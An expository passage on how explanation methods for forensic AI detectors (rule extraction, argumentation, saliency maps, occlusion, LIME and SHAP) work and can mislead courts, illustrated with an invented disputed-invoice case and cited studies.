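1. List the conditions that hold for the disputed invoice, such as "amount just under the limit", "bank account changed within 30 days" and "posted on a Friday".
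2. Start with an empty rule, and make a set of candidates by adding one condition at a time.
3. For each candidate, generate artificial invoices that meet its conditions and take their other values from the data. Run them through the detector and count how often it gives the same answer as for the disputed invoice.
4. Spend further samples on the candidates that are close to the top, until the best few are clear enough.
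5. Add another condition to those and repeat, until a rule's agreement with the detector is very likely to be above a target, typically 95 per cent. If several rules qualify, choose the one that fits the most cases.

The agreement counted in step 3 is the rule's precision. If f is the detector, x the disputed invoice and z an invoice drawn at random, precision is the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z fits the rule. Coverage is the probability that z fits the rule. The empty rule has full coverage, but its precision in the example is under 3 per cent, because the detector flags only 288 of the 10,000 invoices. Adding a condition can raise precision but shrinks coverage.

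Suppose the search ends with the rule about approval limits and bank accounts. The counts below are for the real invoices on file.

| | Fit the rule | Don't fit the rule | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 114 | 174 | 288 |
| Altered | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The rule's precision is 114 out of 120, or 95 per cent, and its coverage is 1.2 per cent. It describes the detector's behaviour on this kind of invoice very well, but it is a poor test for forgery on its own, because half the invoices that fit it are genuine. It would still be useful to an auditor, since only 1 per cent of all the invoices were altered. But if an expert testifies that "the rule is 95 per cent precise", a judge could easily take this to mean that the invoice is 95 per cent likely to be a forgery. The expert would do better to say that the detector flags 95 per cent of such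 invoices, and then say how many turned out to be genuine.

The rule also identifies a group of genuine invoices that the detector flags far more often than its overall error rate suggests. At most 60 of the 114 flagged invoices that fit the rule were altered, so at least 54 were genuine. Only 60 genuine invoices fit the rule, so the false-positive rate among them is at least 90 per cent, compared with 2 per cent across all genuine invoices. A supplier who has just changed banks and whose work costs slightly less than the approval limit is therefore very likely to be flagged. Counsel for such a supplier should ask for the false-positive rate among invoices that fit the rule. In a real case, somebody would have to investigate a sample of those invoices to estimate it.

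Solanke (2022), in *Explainable digital forensics AI*, complains that people tend to explain mainly the items that a model has classified correctly. In the invented example, demonstrating the rule only on altered invoices would make it look like an account of how forgers behave, even though the same rule explains the 54 or more false alarms just as well.

The 174 other flagged invoices, about 60 per cent of the total, don't fit the rule, so the detector must have flagged them for other reasons. An anchor gives conditions that are almost always enough for a flag, but the detector might have flagged the invoice without them. Another rule, perhaps about an odd tax code, might also reach the 95 per cent target for the same invoice. A party choosing between the two would be tempted to present the one that suggests a motive, so opposing counsel should ask how many rules met the target and why the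 expert picked this one.

Artificial invoices cause a further problem when the model is an anomaly detector. Software that mixes values from different invoices may combine a Portuguese supplier with a Danish tax code, and a detector that looks for odd combinations will probably flag the result regardless of the rule's conditions on amounts and bank accounts. The estimated precision is then too high. Counting real invoices, as the table does, avoids this, but if a rule fits only a handful of them, the estimate is based on very little data.

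### Rules that check a network's answers

*Compliance Challenges in Forensic Image Analysis Under the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) argues that current post-hoc methods can't reliably explain every individual prediction, partly because they may be unfaithful to the model. These methods can still reveal some cases where a model is malfunctioning. The xDFAI framework uses extracted rules for this more modest purpose.

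Nayerifard, Amintoosi and Ghaemi Bafghi (2026), in *Source camera attribution using a rule-based explainable convolutional neural network*, apply it to a network that identifies the camera behind a photograph. This can matter when, for example, a party claims to have photographed a document with a particular phone. The framework detects traces of a decision in the network's layers, takes a majority vote among the layers, and extracts a rule in words from the outcome. Depending on how the layers decided, an examiner can then confirm or reject the network's answer. According to the paper, the check identified 27 of the network's 37 wrong answers, and precision rose from 97.33 to 99.2 per cent. (Precision here means how often the network is right about the camera, whereas in Anchors it means how often a model agrees with a rule.)

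These numbers are consistent with one another. If 37 errors are 2.67 per cent of the answers, there were about 1,386 answers. Removing 27 wrong ones leaves 10 errors among 1,359, which is 99.26 per cent correct. If the check had also rejected 109 correct answers, there would be 10 errors among 1,250, which is exactly 99.2 per cent correct. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the rise in precision about how many correct answers the check rejects, and in court one of those might be the answer that clears the defendant. This calculation assumes that 97.33 per cent is the plain share of correct answers, which seems likely because the same researchers reported 97.33 per cent accuracy over 27 camera models for an earlier network, presumably the one they explain here.

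The 10 errors that got through are a worse problem, because each now comes with a rule that seems to confirm it. A network's layers also aren't independent, since they all learned from the same photographs. If one camera's training pictures were mostly of the same building, every layer might learn to recognise the building, and the vote would be unanimous. Using camera identification as a case study, Mostafa, Perez-Gonzalez and Masciopinto (2025) warn in *Exploring the Pitfalls of Black Boxes in Media Forensics* that work with deep networks in this field often fails to deal with biases in experimental design. *Digital Forensic AI You Can Explain*, a separate project on video that also uses the name xDFAI, addresses this more directly. It aims to help examiners assess whether a decision follows the intended logic or comes from what the video happens to show.

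### Arguments with exceptions and rebuttals

Unlike a line in a rule list, a legal rule usually has exceptions. A signed contract binds the person who signed it, unless that person was a child or was forced to sign. Logicians call such a rule defeasible, meaning that it holds unless an exception applies. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, argue that explanations for legal use should use defeasible rules. They describe how a precedent can be written as one defeasible rule favouring the plaintiff, another favouring the defendant, and a priority rule that settles which prevails when they conflict.

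For the disputed invoice, the plaintiff's rule might be that an invoice just under the approval limit with a new bank account is presumably a forgery. The defendant's rule might be that an invoice is presumably genuine if the supplier has confirmed the new account, and the priority rule might let the defendant's rule prevail when both apply. The defendant can attack a premise by showing that the account changed 45 days ago, not within the last 30, or accept the pattern and plead the supplier's confirmation as an exception.

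Software can work out which arguments to accept. In the standard approach, which Phan Minh Dung set out in 1995, the only input is which arguments attack which. The software accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats. Suppose argument A is that the invoice fits the pattern and is therefore a forgery. Argument B, which attacks A, is that a letter from the supplier confirms the new account. Argument C, which attacks B, is that the letter came from the same email address as the suspicious invoice. Nothing attacks C, so the software accepts C, rejects B and accepts A. If the defendant then shows that the supplier has used that email address for years, this new argument attacks C, so the software rejects C, accepts B and rejects A.

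The main attraction is that the explanation allows for innocent causes from the start. A rule list or an anchor can't include "the supplier merged with another firm in March" unless somebody built it in as a feature. Prajescu and Confalonieri also cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an opaque model to look for fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities relied on it to make families repay money. If an official had needed to defend the premise that dual nationality suggests fraud, a lawyer would probably have attacked it at the first hearing.

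This approach explains the detector less well. The argument about the letter concerns whether someone altered the invoice, and the flag is only one of its premises. An argument can be clear, fair and open to challenge and still rest on an inaccurate account of why the detector raised the flag.

Prajescu and Confalonieri call computational argumentation the best-placed method for legal explanation, but they also list empirical validation in judicial settings as an open task. They base their view on how closely the method resembles legal reasoning, which isn't evidence that judges who use it will reject more false findings. Dung's scheme also doesn't account for how strong an argument is, so a doubtful letter can defeat good evidence unless someone adds priorities, and those can be as contentious as the case itself. The scheme also covers only the exceptions that somebody thought to raise,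 which may favour the party with the better lawyer.

### Where rules fail

Rules need conditions that mean something to a person. Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* that individual pixels don't. A juror could follow a rule for the scanned invoice that begins "if pixel 40,212 is darker than pixel 40,213" but would learn nothing about forgery from it. Sound presents the same problem, because a recording is a list of many thousands of numbers per second. Burkhardt and colleagues instead write rules about small patches of an image. These rules stay short because their length depends on the size of the patch rather than the whole image, but somebody still has to work out what a patch represents.

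Another remedy is to measure features that people can name, such as the height of the digits or the spacing of the lines, and apply rules to the measurements. *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* finds no problem in explaining methods that combine understandable features with a simple classifier. But many leading deepfake detectors use deep networks to extract features, to classify, or both. *Towards a Unified XAI based Framework for Digital Forensic Investigations* (2024) recommends models such as decision trees for well-structured data, and post-hoc explanation for images, audio and video. In the invented case, a rule list might suit the ledger entry but not the scan.

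A rule list can become too long to follow even when its conditions are meaningful. The fortieth rule applies only when the first 39 don't, so a full explanation of why it applied includes why each of the others didn't. A witness who reads out only the fortieth rule gives a misleading explanation, even though the rule is quoted exactly from the model. CORELS penalises length for this reason. Anchors can also produce long rules, especially for an invoice that only just crossed the detector's threshold, and a rule with nine conditions may fit only that invoice.

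CORELS takes its yes/no features as given, so somebody must choose the cut-offs beforehand, including what counts as "just under the limit". If the limit is 10,000 euros and "just under" means within 200 euros, an invoice for 9,800 fits and one for 9,799 doesn't. Perhaps nobody can say why the figure is 200, or why the bank account must have changed within 30 days and not 45. The certificate of optimality doesn't justify these choices, because it covers only lists built from those cut-offs. Opposing counsel can ask the expert to rerun the analysis with other values. If the disputed invoice fits the rule at 30 days but not at 28, and the expert has no reason for preferring 30, the rule deserves little weight.

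The hardest failure to spot is a feature that stands in for something else. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes a classifier that sorted computer traffic into attacks and normal use and scored 0.984 on one data set, where 1 is perfect. It had been using the time at which each event was recorded, which reflected how someone had assembled the data, not how attacks work. After the correction, the score fell to 0.662. The paper's system uses factor scores, not rules, but a rule such as "if the event came after 14:05, it is an attack" would have described the faulty classifier faithfully, and a reader might at least have found that rule odd.

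A stand-in is more dangerous when it sounds sensible. Solanke retells a report of a surveillance system that learned to treat three handshakes in a row as a likely drug deal. The rule sounds reasonable, but it could also flag guests greeting each other at a wedding. A recent change of bank account may likewise stand in for being a small supplier, or for having been bought by a larger one. The rule's wording doesn't show this, so someone has to check how many genuine invoices from small suppliers and newly acquired firms the detector flags.

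Missing data can have a similar effect. Vela and Pellicer's original model was designed to use 78 features, but real evidence could supply only a handful, so the model classified a real attack as harmless. An invoice system might leave the date of the last bank change blank for suppliers imported from an older ledger. If the software reads a blank as zero days, it will count all of those suppliers as having "changed their bank account within 30 days", and the rule in the expert's report will look the same as it would for a real change.

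## What does a saliency map reveal?

A saliency map colours the parts of a scanned invoice that influenced the model's output, so it can explain that output without the words that a rule needs. A court might see a red patch over the amount, for example. Several methods produce these maps, and they don't all measure the same thing.

In the invented case, an image model trained on genuine and altered scans gives the disputed scan a manipulation score of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Here f(x) is the score for a scan x, and xᵢ is the brightness of its i-th pixel.

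### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest map shows how much the score would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter:

Sᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

The input gradient measures how sensitive a network's output is to each pixel. Software can compute it for all the pixels at once, but it needs access to the inside of the network. The same calculation works for words. *Empowering Prior to Court Legal Analysis* (Spyridis, Younes and colleagues, 2024) describes a program for lawyers that classifies interview statements as truthful or deceptive and uses the gradient to mark the words to which the classification is most sensitive.

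A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss what produced a score that has levelled off. Suppose the score equals the darkness of a smudge up to 1, then stays at 1 for anything darker. If the smudge has a darkness of 3, making it slightly lighter doesn't change the score. The gradient is therefore zero, and the map leaves the smudge blank even though the smudge produced the whole score.

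Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deal with this by starting from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and fading it gradually into the real scan. The method averages the gradients along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the scan). With a baseline of no smudge, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying this average by the distance of 3 gives the smudge a credit of 1, which is the full score. In general, the credits of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′).

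The choice of baseline strongly affects a saliency map of a document. A pixel that equals the baseline gets no credit, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, the black ink of a forged figure gets no credit, and the map can colour only the paper around the digits. With a white baseline, the ink can get credit and clean paper gets none. An expert could therefore produce either map from the same scan and model.

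Grad-CAM (Selvaraju and colleagues, 2017) works on a late layer of the network instead of on pixels. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids A¹, A², and so on, each recording where the network found some learned pattern. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight wₖ, the average over its cells of the gradient of the score, and then adds the grids together:

M = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Taking the maximum with zero removes every region that counted against manipulation, so the court sees only the evidence for it. The grid may also be coarse. If the layer has 7 × 7 cells and the software fed in a whole A4 page, each cell covers about 3 by 4 centimetres. The software then enlarges and smooths the grid, so a red patch that seems to cover only the amount may also cover the date and the tax number.

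### Covering parts of the invoice

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus described in 2014, needs no access to the inside of the model. Someone covers a region R, runs the scan again and records the drop:

drop(R) = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

Sliding the cover across the page gives a complete map. For the disputed invoice, four runs give these scores:

| Covered region | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
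| Nothing | 0.92 | |
| Amount field | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Stamp | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Blank margin | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Covering the amount field has the largest effect on the score, but covering the blank margin, which contains nothing anyone could have altered, still lowers it by about a third. The grey patch itself affects the score because the model was trained on ordinary scans and has probably never processed one with a grey rectangle on it.

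The patch itself must therefore cause some of the 0.57 drop for the amount field too. Subtracting the margin's drop leaves 0.25, but this correction is rough because a patch may disturb the model more in one place than in another. The stamp's drop is smaller than the margin's, so there is no good evidence that the stamp raised the score. But if the expert crops the margin out of the picture, the stamp will appear to be the second most important part of the invoice.

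The three drops add up to 1.01, more than the whole score of 0.92, so they aren't shares of it. An expert who testified that 62 per cent of the score came from the amount field (0.57 out of 0.92) would be wrong.

A better test would cover several blank areas with patches of the same size and vary what fills them, using blurred paper, white paper, or the amount field from another of the supplier's genuine invoices. If covering the margin lowers the score whatever fills the patch, the margin may contain real evidence, such as traces of file compression that run across the whole page.

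### Maps of where an item is unusual

An autoencoder like the one that Gronewald and colleagues trained on ledger entries can also process scans. If x̂ is its rebuilt version of a scan x, the map colours each pixel by the rebuilding error:

eᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

If the anomaly score is the sum of these errors, the map is an exact breakdown of the score. For example, if the errors add up to 50 and the amount field's error is 30, an expert may say that 60 per cent of the score came from the amount field. It would be a mistake to say this based on an occlusion map.

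This map shows where the scan differs from the autoencoder's reconstruction, so a coffee stain or a new company logo also shows up on it. If a forger pastes in a clean 8 from another genuine invoice, the autoencoder may reconstruct the digit well, leaving the map blank where it should be red. Because the autoencoder compresses the whole page into the same few numbers, something odd in one corner can also spoil the reconstruction of another part.

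A reconstruction-error map from a separate autoencoder would highlight the most unusual parts of a page. Those parts may have had no effect on the image model's score of 0.92, so the map would not explain that score.

### What the colours leave out

Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of a document influenced the model's output, not why. It marks the amount field red whether the field mattered because the digits are in a different font, because that part of the scan is blurred, or because the model learned to treat large amounts as suspicious.

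A red region on a saliency map is not necessarily the altered one. *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (2022) gives the example of a smiling mouth below two frowning eyes. A person or a computer may look at the eyes to judge whether the mouth is fake. Similarly, a model might flag an invoice because the total no longer matches an altered line above it. The map would then show the total in red, although nobody changed it.

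A saliency map also doesn't contain an error rate. Spyridis and colleagues' classifier was right about 86 per cent of statements. They set aside 30 per cent of their 687 statements for testing, so it got about 29 of some 206 wrong. The software can colour the words in those 29 just as brightly as the words in statements it classified correctly. A map can help answer one of the four questions for any explanation, which is what triggered the flag. It doesn't show how often the method flags genuine data or which innocent causes would produce the same result. Researchers have to test whether the map matches the model's calculation.

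### Sanity checks

Julius Adebayo and colleagues published the best-known tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned weights of an object-recognition network with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains the network should change as its weights are replaced. In a second test, they compared maps from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels with maps from networks trained on the true labels.

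Maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network was randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient, hardly changed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because the formula multiplies by the input, which kept the object's outlines visible even when the network was random. Some maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a trained model. On an invoice, such a map would trace the digits and the stamp and look convincing whatever the model had done.

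These checks can show that a map is bad, but passing them is weak evidence that a map is good, because a map may change when the model changes and still mark the wrong regions.

### Cues that a map may not show

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues planted misleading cues in training images, such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They could then confirm that a network relied on a cue and check whether explanation methods revealed it. The methods did poorly when users did not know in advance which cue to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, like the blur. Some saliency maps also pointed to a planted cue when the network did not rely on it.

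A similar problem arose by accident in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector for AI-generated photographs in product reviews. The genuine photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. On test images of products absent from the training data, the detector scored 0.9999 on a measure where 1 is perfect. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP as well, the score fell to 0.7254, because the near-perfect result had come mostly from recognising the file format.

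They tried to repair this by training on generated images converted to WebP. The new detector then caught only 24.7 per cent of generated images in their original format. The genuine photographs still had traces of the marketplace's own compression, so the detector had learned to separate the two sets by that difference instead. Putting both sets through the same final conversion worked better but didn't remove the problem entirely. When the researchers saved 3,000 test images in eight different ways, 33 per cent crossed the detector's threshold in one direction or the other. For generated images the figure was 59.1 per cent. Since half of the 3,000 were genuine, about 7 per cent of the genuine ones must have crossed it too.

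Compression leaves traces across the whole picture, which a heatmap shows poorly. The software still colours some part of the image most strongly, perhaps the mouth of a face or the amount on an invoice. A map can therefore represent the detector accurately without showing that the detector is reacting to how somebody saved the file. A court would learn more from rerunning the detector on copies of the exhibit saved in different ways.

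### Deleting what the map highlights

If a map marks the regions that drove the score, removing those regions should change the score more than removing others. Kuturin and colleagues tested this on 200 photographs with one part changed by editing tools and 60 that were entirely generated. For each map, they blurred the regions in order of importance and recorded the average drop in the score. They then subtracted the drop that a random map produced on the same photograph.

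They compared 17 maps with the random one. Two of the 17, a blob in the centre of the picture and a map of its edges, did not depend on the detector. Of the other 15, 12 beat the random map on edited photographs and 8 beat it on generated ones. The table shows some of the results. Its last column shows how well each map picked out the edited region, with 1 being perfect.

| Map | Extra drop, edited photographs | Extra drop, generated photographs | Match with edited region |
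|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Blob in the centre | no clear difference | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Input gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 0.128 | 0.069 | 0.197 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to this network | no clear difference | −0.042 | 0.112 |

Grad-CAM had passed the sanity checks of 2018, but none of its three variants beat the random map here. Part of the reason may be that it was designed for convolutional networks, while this detector uses a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. A map that marked unusual patches did only a little better than chance on edited photographs (0.051) and showed no clear advantage on generated ones, so the patches that looked unusual were mostly not the ones that affected the score.

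The ranking may not hold for other detectors, kinds of image or deletion tests. The deletion test and the occlusion maps both used blur, which gives occlusion an advantage. On an earlier version of the detector, the measured difference between one family of maps and the random map changed sign when the researchers replaced the blur with an average colour. That earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as genuine, and no map clearly outperformed the random one on it. Kuturin and colleagues report that a comparison by Skliarov and colleagues (2025) found several methods that beat a random baseline on ordinary photographs of objects. An expert who says that integrated gradients "have been shown to be faithful" therefore needs to specify the detector and the kind of image.

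One standard explanation method returned a blank map for every photograph because it did not work with this network's software. A lawyer might wrongly take a blank map to mean that the detector had found nothing suspicious.

Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that Grad-CAM maps on convolutional detectors were more faithful for deepfake programs whose images the detector could more easily tell from real ones, with a correlation of 0.94. This is a comparison of averages, so it doesn't show whether the map of a particular image is right. But it suggests that maps are least reliable on new kinds of forgery, where the detector makes the most mistakes and a judge would most want to check the basis for its result.

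### The 82 per cent figure

Most evaluations of heatmaps from deepfake detectors measure whether the coloured region overlaps the manipulated one. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (Aribe, 2025) describes a fake-face detector with two maps, one from Grad-CAM and one built from forensic traces such as compression blocks. Aribe took 500 fakes that the detector had classified correctly and compared the top 20 per cent of each map with the known manipulated region. A map counted as a match if the area the two shared was at least 30 per cent of the area they covered together. At least one of the two maps matched in 410 of the 500 fakes, or 82 per cent.

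Counting a success whenever either map matches makes both maps look better than they are. If each map matched in 58 per cent of the fakes, independently of the other, at least one would match in 82 per cent. If they never matched on the same fake, the better map could have matched in as few as 41 per cent and the combined figure would still be 82. The forensic map also comes from measured traces in the image, so it may point to the right place even when the detector made little use of those traces.

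A score of 0.3 is easy to reach on faces. Aribe's software had aligned every face before the test, so the manipulated region is usually near the middle. If that region covers 40 per cent of the frame, a fixed blob that covers half of the region and nothing outside it would score 0.5 on every image, even though it doesn't depend on the detector. Aribe gives no result for such a blob. In the tests by Kuturin and colleagues, the centre blob matched the edited region about as well as the best real map did, scoring 0.462 against 0.466.

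The known regions are not exact either. Kuturin and colleagues compared the area each editing tool was told to change with the pixels it actually changed. With one tool, typically about a third of the changed area lay outside the requested region, while with two others it was around 1 per cent or less. A map can therefore score lower for highlighting a real alteration.

But the most serious limitation for a court is that all 500 images were fakes that the detector had correctly identified. Aribe's abstract leaves this out and says that the heatmaps overlapped the manipulated regions "in 82 per cent of cases". A genuine photograph has no manipulated region, so the overlap is always zero and can't distinguish a harmless map from a misleading one. Every map also has a brightest 20 per cent, so a wrongly flagged face will have highlighted areas too, quite possibly around the mouth.

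In a small trial of 50 video clips, Aribe's system wrongly flagged 2 of the 26 genuine ones. The paper reports that flagged manipulations were mainly around the mouth and jaw. It doesn't describe the maps for the two wrongly flagged clips, though those maps would have been more useful to a defence lawyer than all 410 matches.

Missed fakes can also change the result. The detector failed to flag 125 of the 200 edited photographs. When Kuturin and colleagues gave each of those a score of zero, the average match for their best map fell from 0.466 to 0.200.

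### Genuine images that a detector wrongly flagged

Other evaluations leave out false alarms too. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses a better test than overlap, because it compares the effect of covering the region an explanation cites with the effect of covering a similar region it doesn't cite. The detector's error was 45 per cent larger after covering the cited region. But the test used 50 examples, all of which the detector had classified correctly.

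*Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) tests maps only on fake images, on the grounds that when a detector calls an image real, a map marking certain regions as unmanipulated is of little use because a viewer would expect the whole image to be unmanipulated. That is sensible for images the detector calls real, but it doesn't apply to genuine images the detector calls fake. In those cases, the user gets a map of supposed manipulation and has no way of knowing that there was none.

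A genuine image that looks fake to the detector may well produce a sharp saliency map, so a judge may not be able to recognize false alarms by looking for diffuse maps. In one example from *CapsFake* (2025), the map of an edited picture sharply highlights the shoes that the edit inserted, while the map of the original is diffuse. In another, however, the map of the original focuses on the bathroom fixtures.

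*Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) is a rare study that includes maps of false alarms, and its results suggest the opposite. The study applied integrated gradients to CapsuleForensics, a detector then among the best available. In a balanced set of internet videos, 31 per cent of those the detector flagged were genuine. The researchers sorted faces into four groups: fakes the detector caught, fakes it missed, genuine faces it passed and genuine faces it wrongly flagged. They marked the top 10 per cent of pixels on each map and labelled by hand which part of the face these covered.

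In a first round with 30 faces from each of the four groups, the maps marked the eyes, nose and mouth about equally often in every group. The researchers dropped those labels and then labelled 100 faces per group for the features that did seem to differ. Maps for faces that the detector classified as fake were more likely to have no recognisable pattern than maps for faces it classified as real (the odds were about 2.6 times as high), and less likely to mark the background. Diffuse maps were therefore associated with a verdict of "fake" in this study, whereas the diffuse map in the *CapsFake* example with the shoes was of a genuine image.

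The reported comparison combines correct and incorrect "fake" verdicts. It shows how the maps differ between faces the detector calls fake and faces it calls real, but not whether anyone could pick out the false alarms among the flagged faces. The detector and the maps also come from one older system, so the result may not hold for a current one.

The missing comparison would matter for the disputed invoice. The invented detector flagged 90 altered invoices and 198 genuine ones. Suppose a map highlights the amount field on 74 of the altered invoices, or 82 per cent. If it also highlights that field on 40 of the genuine ones, the highlight is a useful sign of forgery. If it does so on 162 of them, which is also 82 per cent, the highlight would not help distinguish a forgery from a false alarm. Testing the map on only the altered invoices would give 82 per cent in both cases.

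## What do factor scores, what-if statements and written reasons reveal?

When a detector flags a ledger entry, the explanation usually consists of numbers or sentences, because the entry has no pixels to colour. A factor score is a number giving the part of the detector's output attributed to one input, such as the amount. A counterfactual explanation, or what-if statement, gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Language models now also write reasons in prose, especially for findings about images.

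### LIME and Shapley values

The researchers who later published Anchors introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME generates many variations on the disputed invoice, runs them through the detector, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the resulting scores. Variations close to the real invoice count for more in the fitting, and the weights in the sum are the factor scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g with the lowest value of

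L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the detector, L is the mismatch between g and f, π determines how much each variation counts, and Ω penalises complexity.

Someone has to choose each of these ingredients. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out that LIME usually makes these choices by rule of thumb, so its scores may not add up to the detector's output. LIME also generates its variations at random, so a second run can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

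SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, does make the scores add up. It borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the disputed invoice's score and the average score. Let M be the number of inputs. Let v(S) be the detector's average score when the inputs in the set S have the disputed invoice's values and the rest have values from other invoices. The factor score of input i is

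φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction looks forbidding, but it only averages over all the orders in which someone could reveal the inputs one by one.

Suppose the ledger detector in the invented example uses only two inputs, the amount and the recent change of bank account. Its average score is 0.10. The score is 0.30 with only the amount known, 0.50 with only the account change known, and 0.90 with both.

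If the amount comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, an increase of 0.20. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.90, an increase of 0.40. SHAP credits the amount with the average of the two increases, 0.30. The account change adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.50. Adding both credits to the starting average gives 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.90, the invoice's score.

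An expert could easily misdescribe that 0.30 as the drop that would follow from giving the invoice an ordinary amount. That drop is actually 0.40 (from 0.90 to 0.50). The two credits also hide how the inputs work together. The amount alone raises the average score by 0.20 and the account change alone raises it by 0.40, but together they raise it by 0.80. SHAP splits the extra 0.20 equally between them. A rule that names both conditions would make the combination obvious, while a bar chart of two factor scores makes each input look suspicious by itself.

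Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley's formula is the only way to divide the score among the inputs that meets three conditions: the credits add up to the score, an absent input gets no credit, and an input's credit doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This is a strong argument for the formula, but it doesn't determine which other invoices should supply the missing values.

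### Choosing the comparison group

If the expert compares the disputed invoice only with others near the approval limit, learning its amount changes nothing, because they all have similar amounts.

| Known about the disputed invoice | Average score, compared with all invoices | Average score, compared with invoices near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Amount only | 0.30 | 0.30 |
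| Account change only | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Credit for the amount** | **0.30** | **0** |
| **Credit for the account change** | **0.50** | **0.60** |

Both columns use the same detector, invoice and formula. A party that wants to suggest a motive would prefer the first column, because it attributes part of the anomaly score to the amount. A supplier with a letter from its bank explaining the new account might prefer the second.

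*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives an even simpler case, a model that adds up four inputs, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. When the item is compared with one whose inputs are all zero, its factor scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The paper then compares the item with 100 random ones whose inputs lie between 0 and 10. In a model that only adds, an input's factor score is its value minus the group's average for that input, here about 5, so the scores become roughly −4, −3, −2 and −1. Changing the comparison group flips every sign and reverses the inputs' order of importance.

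To save time, some programs replace the comparison data with a few typical items. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that this calculates Shapley values for a different comparison group, so the results need not approximate the original values. Two experts could therefore disagree because one left a setting at its default.

A good way to choose the group is to start from the question in dispute. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing comparison data to fit the contrast someone wants explained. The first column of the table fits the question "Why did this invoice score higher than a typical one?", and the second fits "Why did it score higher than others near the limit?" *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) also considers comparison with a single item, which is easy to understand but requires deciding which item to use. For a disputed invoice,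 the supplier's previous undisputed invoice may be a sensible choice.

*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) instead selects comparison items that are similar to the anomaly, and argues that this makes the choice less arbitrary. This avoids comparing a winter evening with a summer morning. But someone still has to decide which similarities count, and any input that is nearly the same in the anomaly and the comparison items will tend to get little credit, as the amount did in the second column.

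SHAP scores also depend on how the missing values are filled in. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by averaging over values that fit the known ones, but their general-purpose approximations often assume that the inputs are independent. The software may then create the same impossible invoices that are a problem for Anchors. Accounting for the links between inputs, however, can give credit to an input that the model never uses. If most suppliers with new accounts are small, supplier size may get credit merely because it is associated with the account change.

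An expert who presents factor scores should therefore name the comparison group, justify it, and say how the scores change with other reasonable groups. If the amount's score falls from 0.30 to 0 with another group, the court needs to know that before hearing a theory about why somebody chose the amount.

### What a factor score cannot predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive factor score does not generally mean that increasing the input will raise the output, and that a score of zero does not generally mean that the input makes no difference. People often make both inferences. A study of cancer trials, for example, took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' measured survival.

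Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the factor scores add up to the difference between the item's output and the average output. Second, if a model adds together separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would have on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem shows that for any factor score, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that input, some model has both. Someone who knows only the factor score may therefore predict the model's response no better than by guessing at random.

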